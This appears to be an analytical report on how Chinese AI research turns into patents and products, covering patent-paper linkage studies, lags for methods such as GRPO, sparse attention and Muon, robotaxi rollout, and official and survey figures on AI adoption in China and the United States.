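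### Where the science behind Chinese patents comes from

Linking patents to papers would be a better test, but citations are a poor way to do it in China. Chinese patents tend to cite Chinese-language papers, and few citation records exist from before 2010. Researchers often study only inventions that also have an American or European patent, which make up 1 per cent of the total. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) links patents to papers by shared vocabulary instead.

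Researchers searched machine translations of the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million Chinese invention patents for phrases from a dictionary built from scientific papers. For each phrase, they found the papers that had used it at least a year before the patent application. This linked 6.4 million patents to 38 million papers. If 1,000 papers used a phrase, each received a thousandth of the link, credited to the country where its last author worked.

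Papers produced in China accounted for 1 per cent of the matches with patents in 2000 and 26 per cent in 2025. The American share fell from 32 to 17 per cent over the same period, and China overtook the United States in 2021. China's lead was larger for more specific knowledge. When a patent and a paper had to share a combination of at least four phrases, China's share in 2025 was 41 per cent and America's was 12 per cent. China also led in AI, although that category included drones and automatic steering as well as machine learning.

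Chen and Esposito checked whether translation had distorted the result by looking at Chinese inventions that also have an American patent, written in English from the start. Chinese papers accounted for 23 per cent of the matches using the translated Chinese text and 21 per cent using the American text, so translation probably makes little difference to the totals.

The large number of Chinese papers is a bigger problem. If a phrase appears in 100 earlier papers and 40 of them are Chinese, China gets 40 per cent of the link, even if the inventor learned the idea from a single American paper. China's share would therefore rise as its scientists published more, whether or not inventors read their papers.

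To address part of this problem, Chen and Esposito also traced each phrase to the country that first used it in a paper. Among phrases less than ten years old when they appeared in a patent, the share that originated in China rose from 7 per cent in 2000 to 46 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 21 to 12 per cent. Among older phrases, 41 per cent still came from the United States in 2025 and only 3 per cent from China. Most phrases in Chinese patents belong to this older group, so China's overall rise comes mainly from Chinese scientists writing many papers about ideas that began elsewhere, as Chen and Esposito acknowledge.

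The 46 per cent figure is the best evidence that Chinese research now supplies new ideas to Chinese inventors. But the check using American text covered the overall shares, not the origin of new phrases. If Chinese scientists and translation software tend to use the same unusual English wording, the method will overcount new phrases from China.

The data on papers have two further gaps that matter for AI. Chen and Esposito's copy of the papers database dates from 9 January 2024 and their phrase dictionary ends in 2023, so terms coined in 2024 can't appear, although the patents run to 2025. The study also includes only journals above a minimum impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. Much of the most important machine learning work first appears at conferences or as preprints, which have no impact factor, so the filter probably removes most of it.

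Patent citations make Chinese AI look less independent. Fang and colleagues found that Chinese AI patents cite American patents more heavily than other Chinese patents do, after allowing for the number of patents available to cite. A Chinese engineer may well build on an American company's invention while using terms common in Chinese papers. Chen and Esposito argue that American limits on sharing science are losing their effect on China, but their evidence is weaker for AI than for fields where journals matter more.

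They also don't separate universities from companies as sources of papers, so their figures can't show how much Chinese firms draw on public research. A useful follow-up would count only patents owned by companies and use the papers' author lists to separate matching papers from universities and institutes from those by companies.

### Why patent lags look so long

Chen and Esposito found that the median phrase reached its peak use in patents 42.7 years after it first appeared in a scientific paper. Elsewhere they describe the same number as the time from a phrase's origin to its appearance in a patent, which would be a different measure. Neither measures how long it takes to convert research into products, because a new patent that mentions a neural network uses a phrase that is many decades old, even if the invention relies on last year's research.

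Different ways of measuring the delay give very different answers:

| Study | Start | End | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Esposito | Phrase first appears in a paper | Year when most patents use it | 42.7 years |
| Chen and Esposito | A paper shares one phrase with a patent | Patent granted | 12.3 years |
| Chen and Esposito | A paper shares four or more phrases with a patent | Patent granted | 7.9 years |
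| Septiandri and colleagues | Paper on responsible AI | First citation in an American patent | More than 8 years |
| Septiandri and colleagues | Paper on responsible AI | First sign of interest in its code | About 1 year |

The last two rows come from *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024), a study of 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 on topics such as fairness and privacy.

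Some of the delay is administrative. American patents typically take 24 to 30 months from filing to grant, according to Septiandri and colleagues. Chen and Esposito's method excludes papers published less than a year before the patent application, so it can't detect very fast conversion.

The delays also vary by field and can get longer. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) found that patents had cited 20 per cent of the papers from four leading conferences on how people use computers, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those published before 2005. The gap between paper and patent had grown over time.

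Some estimates cannot be real delays between research and patenting. Bin Ramli (2026), in *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis*, compared the timing of 20,000 AI preprints and 10,000 American patents and found that patents on each topic peaked two and a half to eight years before the papers. Companies did not patent neural networks eight years before scientists wrote about them, so the result probably comes from an uneven sample with an unusually large number of recent papers.

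### What patents miss in AI

Many AI methods are never patented. Broad AI concepts are hard to protect, as patent attorneys at GJE note in *Why has patent infringement not been in the news about DeepSeek*, and OpenAI has filed relatively few applications. DeepSeek's patents cover areas such as managing training clusters and storing data, according to Managing IP's *Is DeepSeek's intellectual property protection sufficient to counter potential risks?*. The company keeps other work as trade secrets and publishes some openly.

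Other Chinese companies also publish their methods. Papers from ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team make up a large part of the most popular papers on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to the company's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. When rivals copy these methods, the copying does not appear in patent citations.

Public code records this kind of use better than patents do. Of the 1,747 papers that Septiandri and colleagues studied, 860 (49 per cent) had a public code repository, while American patents had cited only 97 (6 per cent). Tsinghua was among the 20 institutions with the most papers in repositories and patents combined, but no American patent had cited any of its papers, so counting only patents would have made its work on the subject look unused.

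These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers drew part of their sample from a website that lists papers with code, which raises the share with repositories. Many repositories also hold code the authors released with the paper, so a repository is evidence that others can use a method, but not that a company has put it in a product. The eight-year patent delay is uncertain too, because the papers were at most about eight years old and few had any patent citations. Still, the gap between one year and eight is wide enough that patents would be a poor measure of how quickly language-model methods spread, since those methods can reach products within months.

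Counts of Chinese AI patents vary widely by source. CGTN gives China around 60 per cent of the world's AI patent filings, while another state broadcaster, CCTV, put its share at 38.58 per cent in April 2025, as zhangxinyue reported in *China Ramps Up AI Innovation as DeepSeek Spurs Global Model Competition* (2025). The same article cites a Stanford University count of 122,511 AI patents worldwide in 2023, only two thirds of the number that Fang and colleagues found in China alone.

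Analysts usually look for signs that a patent is valuable, such as whether the owner keeps paying to maintain it or has filed for protection in several countries, as China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) recommends. These signs work for batteries and drugs, but foreign filing can be misleading for AI. DeepSeek, one of China's most influential AI companies, has filed its patents only in China, so its work would look unimportant by that test.

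## How long does a new AI method take to become a product?

In 2022 a research service for the US Department of Defense concluded that how fast China turns published AI research into working equipment depends on the sector and the technology. Judging by the dates of papers and model releases, Chinese developers of language models have usually put their own new methods into a product within three to seven months. When one firm adopted another's method, the delay ranged from five months to more than a year and a half. Driverless taxis took about five years.

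### The defence inquiry

The service answers technical questions for free and allows four hours of research for each. For *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Transition Timetable*, Ma (2022) searched public documents in Chinese and English and found little information. Ma cites a 2016 speech by Wang Zhigang, then a deputy science minister, who said China had no standard indicators for tracking technology transfer.

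The only delay Ma measures is about 11 years from laboratory to prototype, for heat-resistant materials in hypersonic missiles and vehicles. The materials would have needed longer still to enter service. This delay is a poor guide to AI because a missile material has to survive physical tests at each stage, while a software firm can try out a new training method on computers it already has.

Ma also reported the general view at a Chinese AI industry conference for 2020, which was that only speech recognition was mature, that computer vision and language processing would take "several years", and that driverless cars were unlikely within ten years. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after Ma finished, so language processing took less time than the forecast suggested.

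### Driverless taxis

The forecast about cars was already out of date when Ma repeated it. A month earlier, in August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing had allowed the internet company Baidu to charge passengers for rides in driverless cars. Baidu had launched its Apollo driving project in 2017, so the conversion lag was about five years. It would be much longer counting from the earlier university research on self-driving cars.

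Baidu's taxi service, Apollo Go, completed 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first three months of 2026, or roughly 35,000 a day, more than twice the number a year before (Baidu, 2026). Its rival Pony.ai had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June, according to AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai reports second-quarter robo-taxi revenue up 691.2% to $12.1 million* (2026). By the end of September the fleet had grown by 40 per cent to 2,768, and the company aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to am730's *小馬智行第三季業績 股東應佔虧損按年跌14%*.

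Other figures make the rollout look wider than it is. In November Baidu (2026) said Apollo Go covered 30 cities, but these seem to include London and Hong Kong, where the cars are still being tested. Pony.ai's robotaxi business brought in $17.8 million in the third quarter, while the whole company made an adjusted net loss of $48.9 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026). Robotaxis are a real product in China, but investors are still paying for part of each ride. If the forecasters meant a car that a family can buy and send anywhere without a driver, they may yet be right, because robotaxis only work in areas that a city has approved.

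Regulators now influence how quickly AI methods become products about as much as engineers do. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan. The government then suspended new licences, which kept companies from adding cars or entering new cities, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. It had also suspended new licences for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that taxi drivers would lose their jobs.

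The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that some cities were issuing licences again by July, although neither Baidu nor the government had explained the outage. Some of Pony.ai's growth that summer may therefore have been catching up after the freeze. Baidu's third-quarter results give the distance its cars drove but not the total number of rides, so the effect of the Wuhan suspension on passengers is unclear.

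Baidu's preferred safety measure, airbag deployments, misses cars that stall in traffic, because stalling doesn't set off an airbag. Baidu (2026) reported one deployment for every 14.4 million driverless kilometres up to June. In August China announced its first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles (Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*).

### GRPO: three months or eleven

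Training methods for language models need no licence and no vehicles. DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the better ones more likely. To judge an answer, the training program needs to know how well the model would normally do on that question. The standard method, PPO, trains a second network to predict this, and that network takes up a great deal of memory. GRPO drops it. The model answers each question several times, and the average score of the group becomes the yardstick. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives the core of the method as:

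$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}_{group}$$

*R* is the score of answer *i*, the barred *R* is the group's average, and *A* is the answer's advantage. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The average is 0.25. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training pushes the model towards the right ones.

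In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues) introduced GRPO, which raised a small model's score on competition maths from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. Three of the main contributors did the work as DeepSeek interns while at Tsinghua or Peking University.

GRPO reached a product three months after the paper that introduced it, when DeepSeek released its general chat model V2 in May 2024. Measured to R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, the gap was 11 months. DeepSeek used GRPO at large scale to train R1 to work through a problem at length before answering.

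Other firms seem to have paid more attention to R1 than to the GRPO paper. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. SWE-RL, a GRPO-trained model for fixing software bugs, solved 41 per cent of the problems in a standard test, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Researchers at Meta published it about a month after R1 but a year after the GRPO paper, which suggests that a published method can attract little attention for a year until a successful product uses it.

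### Sparse attention and Muon

When a language model writes the next word, it compares that word with all the text before it, a step called attention. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Native Sparse Attention* that this takes 70 to 80 per cent of the writing time for a text of 64,000 tokens, or word pieces. Their method, from February 2025, summarises the earlier text in blocks and reads in full only the most relevant blocks and the most recent words. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model this way, and it did as well as an ordinary one or better.

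Seven months later, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, its first mainstream model with sparse attention, and cut the price of using its models by more than half. V3.2-Exp replaced the February method with a related one, in which a small trained component picks out single positions in the text instead of blocks. DeepSeek added this to an existing model rather than training a new one from scratch. The idea therefore took seven months and a good deal of redesign to become useful. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on the finished model, cites the February paper.

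Muon is an optimiser, a rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Muon processes the proposed changes to a whole grid of parameters together and evens out their strength across directions, so that a few directions don't dominate. Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States published it in late 2024.

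In February 2025, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI showed that Muon also worked for larger models with two changes, which *MuonAll* (2025) describes. Moonshot added weight decay, which steadily pulls parameters towards zero, and adjusted the size of each parameter's update. It estimated that training with this version needed about half as much computing as with AdamW.

Moonshot's February 2025 paper on the training method Muon used a test model with 16 billion parameters. Five months later, in July, the company released Kimi K2, which had a trillion parameters, some 60 times as many, and was trained with a further modified version of Muon. It wasn't obvious in the spring that this would work so well. An earlier estimate had put Muon's extra computing at only 0.5 per cent for a 405-billion-parameter model. *Dion* (2025) objected that this assumed no repeated calculations, which existing software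 couldn't avoid, and found that computing would limit Muon's speed at that scale.

### Methods in the 2026 models

DeepSeek's V4, which combines methods from several firms, was released on 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). It uses the Muon optimiser (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), so DeepSeek shipped Muon 14 months after Moonshot's paper and nine months after Kimi K2. American researchers were still publishing tests of Muon in July 2026, when *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that it matched or beat AdamW on two large models, one of them NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-V3. That doesn't mean American firms were slower to use Muon, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their optimisers.

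V4 also has a new way of passing information between layers. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its result to a running signal. In September 2024 researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, proposed splitting that signal into several streams that mix. The mixing can amplify the signal until training becomes unstable. DeepSeek's version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections or mHC, limits the mixing to prevent this. DeepSeek posted the mHC paper on 31 December 2025 and released V4 less than four months later.

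V4's attention is closer to the February 2025 design than V3.2's was. Like that design, it compresses the earlier text, picks out the relevant parts and keeps a window on the latest words, but it combines these steps differently. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent as much computing as V3.2 for each new token and 10 per cent as much memory for stored text, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*.

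The quickest transfer between companies also involved DeepSeek's sparse attention. Zhipu used it in GLM-5, released in February 2026, five months after DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp. *LeanSparse* (2026) lists GLM-5 among the models that train with sparse attention from the start. DeepSeek had published the model's weights and code, so Zhipu's engineers could study a working example instead of rebuilding the method from a description.

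### The dates side by side

The lags here are in calendar months, so each can be off by a few weeks.

| Method | Published | Product | Lag (months) | Same organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | February 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 3 | Yes |
| GRPO | February 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 11 | Yes |
| Sparse attention (first design) | February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | 7 | Yes |
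| Sparse attention (V3.2-Exp design) | September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 | No |
| Scaled Muon | February 2025 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 5 | Yes |
| Scaled Muon | February 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | 14 | No |
| mHC | December 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | 4 | Yes |
| Hyper-connections (ByteDance) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | 19 | No |
| U-ViT | September 2022 | Vidu, July 2024 | 22 | No |
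| Diffusion transformer (US) | December 2022 | Sora, December 2024 | 24 | No |
| InstructGPT (US) | March 2022 | OpenAI's developer service, January 2022 | −2 | Yes |

Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is the closest American counterpart to Vidu. William Peebles of the University of California, Berkeley, and Saining Xie of New York University published their diffusion transformer, based on much the same idea as U-ViT, three months after U-ViT appeared. Peebles then joined OpenAI and helped lead Sora's development.

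OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024, 14 months after the diffusion transformer paper, and opened it to customers that December, 24 months after the paper. The Chinese company Shengshu first showed Vidu in April 2024 and opened it to the public in July, 22 months after the U-ViT paper and two months after Vidu's own technical paper. OpenAI was therefore quicker to demonstrate its model, but Shengshu took slightly less time to release a product. One pair of cases can't settle which country is quicker, but this one shows no large Chinese advantage.

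### How fast did Chinese firms answer o1?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained the model. DeepSeek put a preview of a reasoning model into its chat app on 20 November, ten weeks later, and Alibaba released the weights of its reasoning model QwQ the following week. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5. Both companies published papers explaining how they had trained their models.

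Four months is very quick, but it measures how long DeepSeek took to match a competitor's product. That is easier than converting a research result, because o1 had already shown that the approach worked and was worth the money. DeepSeek had also already published GRPO seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, so the work behind R1 took much longer than four months.

### From robot prototype to mass production

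Robots are hardware, like driverless cars, but one Chinese company reports a lag closer to the language models' lag. Zerith, a start-up in Hefei founded by young Tsinghua graduates, makes a wheeled humanoid robot that cleans the toilets at the city's airport. The company went from a laboratory prototype to mass production within a year and won orders worth more than 100 million yuan, according to Xinhua's *From lab to market, China accelerates frontier tech deployment* (2026).

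The robot's one year is counted from a working prototype, the stage at which the 11 years for hypersonic materials end. Xinhua, the state news agency, doesn't say how long the earlier research behind the robot took or how many robots the factory has made. At an assumed price of 100,000 yuan, the orders would be for about 1,000 robots, though orders can fall through. The robots already in use are spread over "more than 20 venues".

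Zerith's choice of customers probably explains some of its speed. It sells to airports, shopping malls and hotels, where the robot repeats a few tasks in a building that someone else maintains. A robot that can cope with any household is not yet a product. The company regards private homes as the eventual market and wants to gather data from hotels and laundries first.

Pony.ai and Baidu also started in approved districts and then widened them, but taxi failures have more serious consequences than a cleaning robot stopping in an airport toilet. After 100 taxis stalled on fast roads, licences were suspended nationwide.

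### Why the lags look so short

The list covers only methods used in successful models, so it leaves out ideas that never reached a product. One possible example is Engram, a memory component that DeepSeek and Peking University published in January 2026. DeepSeek left it out of V4 and has earmarked it for V5. Most other unused methods are harder to notice because firms rarely announce that they have dropped a method.

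Facial recognition came into use for payment and entry at Chinese shops and ticket gates within a few years. Masks, fraud and privacy lawsuits then turned businesses against it, and the Supreme People's Court required customers' explicit consent from August 2021. By 2025 Tencent was exhibiting a palm scanner instead. *China's Speed in AI Leaves Japan in the Dust* (2025) describes this history and argues that China is fast because it runs the trial and the market launch almost at the same time. A table of lags between research and product would count facial recognition as a quick success and omit the cost of removing the machines.

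Publication dates can also make conversion look faster than it was. OpenAI made its InstructGPT models, which it had trained on human feedback, the default for developers in January 2022 and posted the paper in March, so the measured lag was negative. Something similar may have happened with mHC. DeepSeek had probably decided to use the method before it published the paper, since four months is little time to train, test and release a model the size of V4. A company can also hold back a paper until the product is nearly ready, which shortens the measured lag.

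Most of the short lags also come from firms using their own work. The inventors sit near the people who train the next model, and their code already runs on the company's machines. These cases are good evidence of how DeepSeek and Moonshot organise research, but weak evidence of how well China's universities pass results to industry, which is the main aim of the government's conversion policy. Universities contributed to GRPO and sparse attention through students who were working at DeepSeek. Only four cases in China crossed from one organisation to another, and they took between 5 and 22 months.

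Researchers could get a fairer number by listing every training or design method that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team published in 2025, then checking the technical reports of later models for each one. The share in use after 12 months would show how often methods get adopted, because the unused ones would be counted too. Firms that keep their methods secret, including the leading American ones, would still be missing, so the result would be more useful for comparing Chinese companies with each other than for comparing China with the United States.

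## How fast do AI products spread through the Chinese economy?

A training method can reach a chatbot within months of its publication, but its value to the economy depends on how many people and companies use the chatbot. Official Chinese figures for 2026 put the share of firms using AI anywhere from a tenth to four fifths, depending on which firms officials include and what they count as AI. Chinese consumers have taken up AI very quickly. Companies have been slower, and the figures don't show clearly whether they are ahead of or behind American companies.

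### The AI Plus targets

*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the State Council document behind AI Plus, sets out plans to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main numerical target is for the "penetration rate" of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision.

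The National Development and Reform Commission coordinates the work, and every region and ministry must carry it out in a way that suits local conditions. The HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* reports that Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, who study Chinese industrial policy, call this "cascading" implementation, because local governments quickly turn central targets into their own mandates. Some cities go further than the national plan. Chongqing's AI Plus plan of December 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent by 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and more than 80 per cent by 2027.

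The State Council document doesn't explain how to measure the rate, and the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, found no other guidance. Officials could count the share of people who own an AI device, the share of new devices that have AI functions, or the share of firms that run an agent. The choice greatly affects how soon China could reach 70 per cent. Companies shipped more than 100 million smart devices, including AI phones and computers, in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). China had 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). At 200 million devices a year, it would take almost four years to supply 70 per cent of those users. If the rate means the share of new phones with AI functions,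 China could reach 70 per cent much sooner, because people replace their phones.

Officials have made some progress on the device half of the target. CCID, a research institute under the industry ministry, complained that companies used the labels "AI phone" and "AI computer" loosely because there were no agreed grades, according to a May 2026 summary by the news site Huanqiu. New national standards define AI devices, sort them into levels and set out tests, according to CCID (2026). They don't cover whether owners use the AI functions.

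A related plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets targets that are easier to check, including 1,000 industrial agents, 100 datasets and 500 typical applications. But most of these targets measure what suppliers produce, so an agent can count towards the 1,000 even if no factory uses it.

### What counts as AI in a factory

More than 30 per cent of manufacturers with yearly sales of at least 20 million yuan used AI in the first half of 2026, the industry ministry's chief engineer said in July (reported in Yicai's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026)). The ministry repeated the figure in December, but neither announcement explained how much AI a firm has to use to be counted. A factory with one AI camera that looks for scratches might count the same as one that plans its whole production with AI.

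A planning commission official gave a far higher figure, more than 80 per cent penetration in "key industries", according to Global Times' *China’s high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation*. Both figures could be right if an industry counts as penetrated once some of its firms use AI, but the newspaper does not define penetration.

A report presented at a manufacturing conference in Hefei in September 2026 gives a separate figure for large models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Manufacturers used AI in 34.2 per cent of the tasks that the government treats as priorities, 5.5 percentage points more than a year earlier. Only 10.6 per cent of large manufacturers used large models, according to Exame's *Um terço das áreas prioritárias da indústria chinesa já adota inteligência artificial* (2026). If "large manufacturers" refers to the same size threshold,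 about a third of the manufacturers that use any AI use large models. The rest probably rely on older techniques such as machine vision.

Officials also count smart factories. China has more than 10,000 at the "advanced" level, up from about 8,200 at the end of 2025, and China Daily reports that they widely use AI to inspect products, monitor production and diagnose faults. China has roughly half a million industrial firms above the official size threshold, so the number of advanced factories is equal to about 2 per cent of that total. The label also covers a good deal of ordinary automation. In October 2026 the industry ministry was still urging basic and advanced factories to strengthen their digital and network foundations, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet.

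Only the 15 "flagship" factories, the top tier, use AI in more than 70 per cent of business tasks, according to World Journal's *AI領航… 中國累計建4.3萬智能工廠 樹立轉型標竿*. One of them, a steelworks in Nanjing, runs 165 models on its production lines and credits them with more than 500 million yuan in savings and extra earnings. The ministry says the flagship factories raised productivity by 29 per cent on average and cut defects by 47 per cent. It chose these factories because they had done well, so gains at ordinary plants will probably be smaller.

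### 700 million users, or 160 million

By the end of June 2026, more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, published the figure in September, and Wang's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026) describes it as an estimate. The centre had counted 602 million users six months earlier and about 250 million at the end of 2024, so growth is slowing but still fast. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of users asked AI questions.

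Microsoft's estimate is far lower, at 16.4 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 31.3 per cent in the United States (Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*). China has about 960 million people of that age, so this would be roughly 160 million users. Microsoft counts anyone who visits one of 19 AI tools even once in the period. It bases the estimate on anonymous data from its own products, adjusted for factors such as the market shares of different devices (*The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, 2026).

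Microsoft's figure for China is probably much too low. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), it has limited coverage of parts of the country and leaves out AI built into other software. People in China also mostly use Chinese apps on phones, where Microsoft has little data. The Chinese figure could be too high, since someone who tried a chatbot once in spring may count as a user, but it would have to be more than four times too high for Microsoft's to be right.

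The American share rose to 33 per cent in the second quarter, according to ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). A larger share of people may therefore use AI in China than in the United States, but the Chinese centre and Microsoft count users differently.

### Chinese and American companies

Between 17 and 20 per cent of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. This is a stricter test than any that Chinese officials have described, because a trial in January doesn't count in March. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a firm that used it only for marketing may have answered no.

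The result also depends on how statisticians weight the firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses the same survey, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when larger employers counted for more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of individuals in a separate survey said they used generative AI for work.

| Share | Who | What counts as use |
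|---|---|---|
| Over 30% | Chinese manufacturers above the size threshold | AI technology, with no published minimum |
| 10.6% | Large Chinese manufacturers | Large models |
| 17–20% | American firms of all sizes with employees | Any business function, past two weeks |
| 32% | The same, weighted by employment | Any business function, past two weeks |
| About 41% | American individuals | Generative AI for work |

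The Chinese figure of 30 per cent is much higher than the American 18 per cent, but it excludes small firms, which make up most of the American sample. More than a third of the largest American firms used AI in August 2026, compared with about a fifth of the smallest, according to *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*. Manufacturing is in the lower half of American industries for AI use (NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*). A mid-sized manufacturer may therefore be slightly more likely to use AI in China than in the United States, but the difference could easily disappear if the Chinese survey asked only about use within a two-week period.

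### Does China invent better than it spreads?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024) that China is better at producing new AI than at getting its economy to use it. He treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which brings its benefits only when many industries reorganise around it. On this view, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century because it used machine tools across almost all its industries, and leadership in the newest sectors mattered less. Two years of data are too few to test a theory about change over decades. But Ding's criticism that China's government focused mainly on invention is out of date, since AI Plus is a policy for spreading AI. Chen and Rithmire call China's approach "diffusion-forward".

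Ding argues that China was slow to adopt earlier digital tools, so it will be slow with AI. The essay's evidence was already old at publication. American firms' cloud adoption rate was over 85 per cent in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate, and in 2020 fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had started projects that use data to improve their operations. The Hefei report shows much wider use, with digital tools in 69.5 per cent of production work and 81.4 per cent of management. It may not cover small firms, though, and the industry ministry's advice to smart factories suggests that many still lack the basics. This part of the argument is weaker than it was, but it probably still holds for small firms.

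Ding also expected censorship and data rules to slow the spread of AI. Draft rules in 2023 would have required developers to verify the truth of their training data, but the government later relaxed some of the provisions, as Ding acknowledges. By early 2026 the internet regulator had recorded more than 1,177 generative AI services, nearly a quarter of them from state-linked organisations. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so it is hard to argue that regulation has kept them from the public. This success is less surprising in light of Ding's observation that China spreads consumer technology well, as it did with mobile payments.

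The argument about skills has held up better. Ding put China's pool of AI practitioners at less than half the American one, and cited a ministry estimate that the country was short of 5 million AI workers. The comparison may have changed since, but the need for practical skills remains. In December 2026 the Internet Society of China started a programme to train people to install and run AI systems.

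Ding also argues that Chinese universities and firms work together too little. From 2015 to 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers with both university and company authors as Chinese researchers did. The patent evidence from Fang and colleagues supports this, since Chinese private firms cite university patents less readily than American companies do. But DeepSeek's student interns helped to invent GRPO, and firms commission large amounts of university work. Joint papers also matter more for inventing AI than for installing it. A furniture factory that wants a machine to spot cracked panels needs an engineer who can set one up, even if that engineer has never written a paper.

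The essay therefore still describes Chinese companies well but Chinese consumers poorly. Ding wrote that the gap between invention and use is not unique to China, and the American business figures support this.

### What holds factories back

Better models don't automatically solve the problems with data, reliability, varied production settings and cost that Yang Chao, a State Council researcher, cited in November 2026. A chatbot that gets one answer in a hundred wrong can still be useful, but an inspection system with the same error rate would misjudge 100 brake discs a day on a line that makes 10,000. The system also needs pictures of faulty discs to learn from, and a good factory makes few faulty discs.

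Varied production settings raise the cost further. A supplier that has trained a system to inspect brake discs must collect new images and run new tests before selling it to a gear factory. Software companies usually make money by selling the same product many times, but here each sale is partly a new project. Zhipu had the same difficulty when it earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers.

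These obstacles have changed little in three years. Ding quotes a 2023 report by the Chinese technology site Leiphone that cited general models' poor performance on specific industrial tasks, the cost of adapting them and the difficulty of comparing them. Models have improved greatly since then, but in December 2026 Global Times still listed fragmented uses and high deployment costs as obstacles.

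Xin Guobin, a vice minister at the industry ministry, said in August 2026 that the ministry wants to train specialist service companies to write down what experienced factory workers know and build it into light, cheap products (UDN's *陸工信部副部長：中國已經有近200項人工智慧關鍵標準成功研製*). The pilot bases have a similar purpose. This approach seems better than further subsidies for large models, because it addresses installation costs. Yang expects AI's contribution to economic growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure in the short term. Growth figures could therefore rise as data centres are built, before factories benefit much from them.

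### Why customers pay so little

Chinese companies and consumers use a lot of AI but pay little for it. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) visited Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 and reported in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that text models and general assistants earn little revenue inside China. Video generation is the exception, since both consumers and businesses pay for it. Growth for the Chinese laboratories now comes mainly from abroad. The report relies on conversations at the conference rather than company accounts, so it can't show how large the domestic market is.

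Low prices explain part of the weakness. The research firm IDC found that leading Chinese models cost a sixth to a tenth as much per token as foreign competitors such as Google's Gemini, so a Chinese developer would have to process six to ten times as much text to earn the same revenue. Companies also have little reason to pay more when they can download a good open-weight model and run it themselves.

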